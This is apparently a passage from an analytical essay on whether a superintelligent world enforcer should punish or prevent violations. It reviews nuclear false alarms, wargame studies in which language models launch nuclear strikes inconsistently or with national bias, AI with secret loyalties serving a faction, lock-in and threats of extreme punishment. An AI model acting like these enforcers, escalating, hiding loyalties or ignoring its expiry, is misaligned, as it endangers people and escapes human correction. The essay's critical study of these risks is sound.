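| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence, mostly unnoticed | Work on a rival superintelligence | Prevents | Nothing planned |
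| Protector god | A superintelligence, in secret | Threats to human happiness | Prevents | Nothing planned |
| *The Day the Earth Stood Still* | Robots | Aggression | Punishes | Nobody can revoke them |
| "With Folded Hands" | Robots | Anything that might harm a person | Prevents | Nobody can switch them off |
| MAIM | Rival states | A bid for AI dominance | Prevents, and deters by threatening to | One state becomes too strong to sabotage |
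| 2025 draft agreement | Member states | A project that threatens to create superintelligence | Prevents | Each use of force ends when the danger does |
| Demonstrating restraint | The leading state binds itself, partly through its AI | An attempt to threaten another state's survival | Prevents, or makes it costly | May need to last only until rivals catch up |

The triggers differ in how much they leave to the enforcer's judgement. Two inspectors who visit an unauthorised uranium mine, or find a training run over a fixed limit, will usually agree about what they have seen. They could easily disagree about whether a company is making a bid for dominance, whether a new technology threatens the Nanny's work, or whether a kitchen knife might harm its owner. The 1946 consultants considered their trigger one of the great advantages of their plan, because the existence of any unauthorised operation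 would be an unmistakable danger signal. An AI guardian with supreme power could settle any disagreement by itself, so its designers may feel less need for a precise trigger, even though that power would make precision more important to its subjects.

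## What happens when the enforcer is wrong or corrupt

A guardian that settles every disagreement by itself will settle some of them wrongly. It may get the facts wrong or enforce a bad rule. A faction may have taken control of it, or its designers may have given it the wrong aims. Whether punishment or prevention does more damage depends on which of these failures has occurred.

### Mistaken facts

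Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Ground radar gave Soviet leaders at most 15 minutes' warning, and they hoped the new satellites would double it. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight, which the satellite's sensors mistook for the hot gas behind a rocket.

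Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked these warnings, decided nobody would start a war with just five missiles and took no action. He also distrusted the new satellites, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, and the radar showed nothing unusual. He was right, but Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says he received an official reprimand for not following protocol.

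The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) explains that the Soviet Union designed the warning system to improve its chance of retaliating. Leaders who feared losing their missiles in an attack had to consider retaliating before the first bomb landed, when their only evidence of an attack was a sensor reading. If they had believed the satellite, they might have killed millions of people because of a false alarm caused by sunlit clouds. Kahn's original doomsday machine would not have gone off that night, because it triggers only after five bombs explode.

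A singleton that relies on punishment can spend months checking whether someone built a weapon or a water pump, unless the suspected violation threatens its own survival. A singleton that relies on prevention has to act sooner, so it often has weaker evidence and makes more mistakes, but many of those mistakes are easier to undo than wrongful punishments.

American forces nearly made a mistake of this kind in spring 2026, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed troops were preparing to board it, and planes were in the air, when officials looked more closely and found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

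Boarding the ship might have started a fight with a nuclear power. A singleton would not face that danger, and could release the ship and pay the owners for the delay.

The cost of a wrongful restraint depends on how quickly somebody corrects it. Suppose that the singleton closes an innocent person's workshop, which costs her c units a day, and that each day there is a chance q that a review discovers the mistake. On average she loses

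c / q

If c is 1, she loses 20 units when q is 5 per cent and 10,000 units, or more than 27 years of work, when q is one in 10,000. A restraint that nobody reviews can hurt an innocent person as much as a harsh punishment. A small fine is as easy to reverse as a short closure, but the singleton cannot reverse an execution.

A singleton may also make the same mistake everywhere at once. When one country's police misread a chemical test, police in a neighboring country may still read it correctly. If one program enforces the rules for the whole world, a single bug could imprison every owner of a certain type of pump on the same morning, or shut down every DNA synthesis machine during an epidemic. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, notes that a singleton would directly control all of a society's security forces, including its nuclear strategy.

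The Soviet response to the false alarm suggests a partial remedy. Forden and colleagues report that the next year the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a backup satellite over the eastern Atlantic. Two sensors could then view the American missile fields from very different angles, so a reflection could not cause a false reading in both. A second satellite in the same position would have registered the same false launches as the first.

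### How AI models behave in simulated crises

Petrov's scepticism prevented a disaster, and an AI enforcer would need some equivalent. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, says that American warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. Tests of language models in imaginary nuclear crises give some idea of how they would respond to a warning, although developers have since replaced most of the models tested.

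In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides sent nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations, in 95 per cent of the games. (Some accounts mistakenly give this as the share in which models used nuclear weapons.) The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of their games, depending on the model, but a model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. No model made a concession, even when losing.

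Threats worked badly in these games. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. When two copies of Claude played each other, each found the other highly credible, and they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. These rivals were of similar strength, so subjects facing a singleton might give in far more readily.

Payne also built in accidents that occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one. Only that model was told about the accident. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into all-out war. An enforcer that punishes whatever it sees would treat such an accident as a deliberate attack, while one that only blocks the missiles would not need to determine whether anyone meant to launch them.

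Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, came closer to a singleton's position by removing the possibility of retaliation. Nine models advised a country called Alpha, which had the only nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest for a resource. Launching would destroy the other country and guarantee a win. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model launched when the prompt was in English:

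| Model | Alpha losing badly | Sides level | Alpha already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 | 88 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 83 | 100 |

The last column covers cases where Alpha would have won without launching. The prompt presented the contest as an academic game, said that the models' leaders expected them to win, and never mentioned civilians, so the numbers are high partly because the models were following instructions. The effect of language is harder to excuse, because an enforcer's decision to destroy a country should not depend on the language it reasons in. With a Japanese prompt, Claude Sonnet's launch rate when Alpha was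 already winning fell from 40 per cent to zero.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found more restraint. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy. On the questions about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and to use them in under 2 per cent. But when a model was asked the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A punisher this inconsistent could give two people very different sentences for the same act.

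How AI players behave in a war game may depend as much on the game's rules as on the model. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis in which AI players kept finding ways to avoid war. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave one side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times and warn that they can't tell what caused the difference. If the objective did, designers should be careful about telling an enforcer to win.

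In 46 nuclear matches of *Age of LLM*, a strategy game between pairs of models, no losing side launched first on suspicion alone. *Age of LLM* (2026) attributes the absence of mutual destruction mainly to the rules, which kept launches secret until it was too late to respond. But the models could still have struck on suspicion, so their restraint is mildly reassuring about AI enforcers that suspect a violation but can't confirm it.

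Models can also be biased. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on their own side, if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the civilians on the other side were American, but struck 27 times when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The strike was meant to prevent an attack, but the same bias would be just as harmful in deciding whom to punish.

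These are simulations with no real consequences, and Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should use such wargames to guide policy without an auditable case that doing so is safe. They are most useful for finding faults, and the faults found so far are a good reason not to let a language model impose an irreversible sanction, since a second run of the same model might have spared the accused.

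### Mistaken rules

An enforcer can get every fact right and still do harm if the rule is bad. People often discover that a rule is bad by breaking it. In March 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Claudette Colvin, a 15-year-old Black girl, for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Rosa Parks also refused that December, and Black residents boycotted the buses for more than a year. Colvin and three other women sued, and in 1956 the courts ruled that segregation on the city's buses was unconstitutional.

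Unlike a complaint, disobedience of this kind forces officials to enforce the law where everyone can see what that involves. It also shows how strongly people object, because they are willing to be punished for breaking the law. Martin Luther King wrote that someone who breaks an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". If the forbidden act turns out to hurt nobody, that is evidence that the law was unnecessary.

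Suppose Montgomery had instead installed seats that only white passengers could unfold. Colvin could still have complained or gone to court, but she could not have sat down and refused to move. There would have been no arrest to protest, and most white residents might never have had to think about the rule. Under complete prevention, a dissenter can only argue against a law, because she cannot break it and accept the consequences as she could under a system of punishment.

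Near-certain punishment can suppress the same evidence. The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike argued in a 2013 essay, *We Should All Have Something to Hide*, that perfectly effective police would have stopped people from finding out that some laws were wrong. He asked how voters would have decided to legalise cannabis or same-sex relationships if nobody had ever got away with breaking the laws against them.

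Mild sanctions largely avoid this problem. Suppose a singleton mistakenly bans a harmless activity that 1,000 people enjoy, and they value it at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 200 units. The singleton catches everyone who breaks the ban. If the fine is 100 units, about 500 people carry on and pay it. The singleton can observe that no harm follows and that hundreds of people value the activity at more than 100 units. If the fine is 190, about 50 people carry on. If the fine is more than 200, or if a barrier makes the activity impossible, nobody carries on and the singleton learns almost nothing.

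Learning from violations is too dangerous when the ban covers weapons that could destroy a city. But even that ban could be too broad if it also covered a machine that can make vaccines as well as plagues. A preventive singleton would need another way to discover that the ban is too broad, such as letting a few closely watched laboratories do the forbidden work and comparing the results.

Mass disobedience has also ended bad laws by making them expensive to enforce, as with the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. A singleton with millions of tireless AI officers would not face that pressure, whether it punished violations or prevented them, so it would need its own motivation to find out when its rules were wrong.

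### Capture by a faction

A small group might take over the singleton and use it against everyone else. No outside power could intervene, and the singleton's subjects would also lose two slower protections that Bostrom describes. In a world with several states, a badly run state may fall behind its competitors, and its people may see a more flourishing society abroad and demand reform.

The economist Bryan Caplan gave a detailed version of this argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He thought the great weakness of totalitarian regimes had been succession. The Soviet Union became less brutal after Stalin died, and China did after Mao, because the next leaders were less committed to the old system. Free countries nearby also showed people what they were missing. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last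 at least a thousand more. He lowered the estimate to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remained.

These figures are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much importance Caplan gave rival states in bringing down a tyranny. An AI singleton would also remove a tyranny's other weakness, the need for a successor, because it does not grow old.

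Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could keep an institution stable for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. Human institutions drift because people die and their replacements want different things. An AI's goals can be stored as data, copied to many places and checked for errors, so damage to one copy does not change them. Later AIs can consult an unaltered early version whenever they are unsure what the founders wanted. Under Riedel's definition, given in *What is lock in*, an AI singleton whose values never change has locked them in.

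Even if a singleton AI stores its goal perfectly, its interpretation of that goal may drift, because a goal written today may be ambiguous in a world its writers never imagined. This drift might eventually end a tyranny, but it could also make it worse, and people would have to live under the tyranny in the meantime.

Enforcement machinery is more useful to a tyrant the more purposes it can serve. A worldwide camera network used to find weapon builders can also be used to find journalists if somebody changes the list of targets. The faction could then arrest them before they publish or imprison them afterwards. Machine tools that can't cut one critical shape are also a form of prevention, but they are nearly useless for suppressing a newspaper. The most dangerous system to capture is one that combines general surveillance with fast enforcers, because it could break up an opposition before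 its members had met.

A captured system that only punishes leaves the opposition slightly more room to act than one that prevents violations. People can gather and publish if they accept the punishment, and a large enough crowd may persuade the enforcers to change sides. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces did not fire on about 70,000 demonstrators, and the country's leader lost office nine days later. AI enforcers would make such an outcome much less likely, because the faction in control would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse an order.

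*Here Are The Pathways* describes several ways AI could help a group seize power. One is secret loyalty, where somebody gives an AI a hidden objective to advantage a particular person or group. A singleton with such a loyalty could enforce fair rules for years before anyone noticed the loyalty. Even then, its subjects might be slow to react, as the agents in the simulated town were when their host cheated.

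### Limits on the enforcer

Advocates of a worldwide enforcer have proposed limiting its mandate, sharing the job of verifying its decisions, and setting an expiry date for its powers. Such limits work best when they are built into the equipment. A written rule against reading private letters depends on the enforcer's goodwill, but a sensor that detects only enriched uranium can't read letters even if a tyrant controls it. A narrow mandate is therefore easier to guarantee when the enforcer prevents violations by restricting a few rare materials than when it has to watch everyone, whether to prevent violations or to punish them.

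Shared verification means the singleton may act only when separate bodies agree about the facts. Suppose three inspectors each wrongly accuse 1 per cent of innocent people and clear 1 per cent of violators, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the singleton acts when two of the three agree, both error rates fall to about 0.03 per cent. If it requires all three to agree, it wrongly accuses one innocent person in a million but misses about 3 per cent of violators.

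A singleton could require all three inspectors to agree before an irreversible punishment, since it has time to keep investigating. Two votes might be enough for an interception that it can reverse within a day. These voting rules don't help much if the same company built all three inspectors, because they may share a blind spot or a secret loyalty. *Here Are The Pathways* lists audits for secret loyalties and better security during training as ways to reduce that risk.

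Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain different societies within itself. This would restore some of the protection that independent states provide, since people could compare the societies and perhaps move between them. But it would not give people an army that could remove the singleton.

An expiry date is meant to stop temporary powers from becoming permanent. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a worldwide halt to advanced AI development that would last until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which might take decades. They prefer this plan to three alternatives but still rate its risk of harmful lock-in as medium, compared with high for a plan in which the US government races to control AI worldwide.

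Powers that lapse unless people renew them are safer from capture than powers that continue until people end them, because a faction can block a vote more easily than it can win one. But a lapse could be disastrous if the dangerous weapon still existed, and a supreme enforcer could ignore the expiry date. The techniques that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could help make the enforcer respect that date, since an AI that can preserve a tyrant's goals for a million years could also preserve the goal of shutting down on time.

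### Aims that were wrong from the start

The designers might also give the singleton bad aims without realising it. Some researchers focus on s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and threats are one of their main concerns. In 2020 Jesse Clifton, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, set out a research agenda on how conflicts between powerful AI systems could lead to catastrophe, including when threats are carried out.

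To make a threat effective, the threatener picks what the target most wants to avoid. If the target cares about suffering, that may be a great deal of suffering. Most threats might succeed without anyone being hurt, but some fail because one side misjudges the other or because both have committed themselves irrevocably. The harm that follows is terrible by design, unlike the harm from most accidents.

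If a singleton threatens each subject with a sanction of 100 units of suffering and 1 per cent of them defy it, it inflicts an average of 1 unit per subject. If it instead threatens a million units and only one subject in 10,000 defies it, the average is 100 units. The harsher threat deters more people but causes 100 times as much suffering. Mistaken punishments widen the gap, because innocent people can't avoid a sanction by fearing it.

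Death has limited how much human rulers could punish their victims. A singleton that could prolong life, or run conscious minds on computers, could threaten punishments much worse than death. It would have a reason to do so, because no existing penalty deters the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. If its designers had also given it a desire for retribution to make its threats credible, an error in that desire could lead it to inflict enormous punishments for trivial offences.

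Causing more pain does not make prevention more effective. Once the singleton has taken the builder's parts, hurting her would achieve nothing further, so a preventive singleton with slightly wrong aims has no reason to maximise anyone's suffering. But the most reliable way to prevent violations is to leave no one able to commit them, so a singleton that aimed only at prevention might confine or kill everyone. Anyone who thinks extreme suffering is worse than extinction has a strong reason to fear the punisher more, though someone who thinks losing the whole human future is the greatest possible loss may disagree.

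The main argument against total prevention is that it removes every means of resistance. If the singleton's aims are wrong, its subjects may need to sabotage it, hide people from it or build something it forbids. Under a system of punishment they can still try, although they may suffer for it.

This argument is persuasive when the enforcer is a human dictatorship, because its power depends on millions of people who might stop cooperating. It is weaker when the enforcer is a superintelligent singleton, which could by definition stop a rebellion even if it only punished other violations. Disobedience could then work only by persuading the singleton to change, which requires that its aims leave it open to persuasion.

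Some s-risk researchers have looked for ways to make failed threats harmless. In 2017 Tobias Baumann proposed giving an AI a surrogate goal, which is a goal added so that others will threaten it instead of the AI's original goals. His example was preventing the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact diameter. If an AI subject really cared about this as much as about its other goals, a singleton could deter it by threatening to make spheres. If the threat failed and the singleton carried it out, this would waste platinum but hurt nobody. Human subjects could not adopt such a goal at will, and an AI might only pretend to have it.

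A limit on severity is simpler and would protect humans too. Designers could give the singleton no punishment worse than ordinary prison and prohibit it from building the means for anything harsher. This would lose some deterrence, mostly against people whom a preventive system would have to stop anyway. But the singleton could ignore the prohibition unless respecting the limit were one of its aims, so the designers would have to get at least that aim right.
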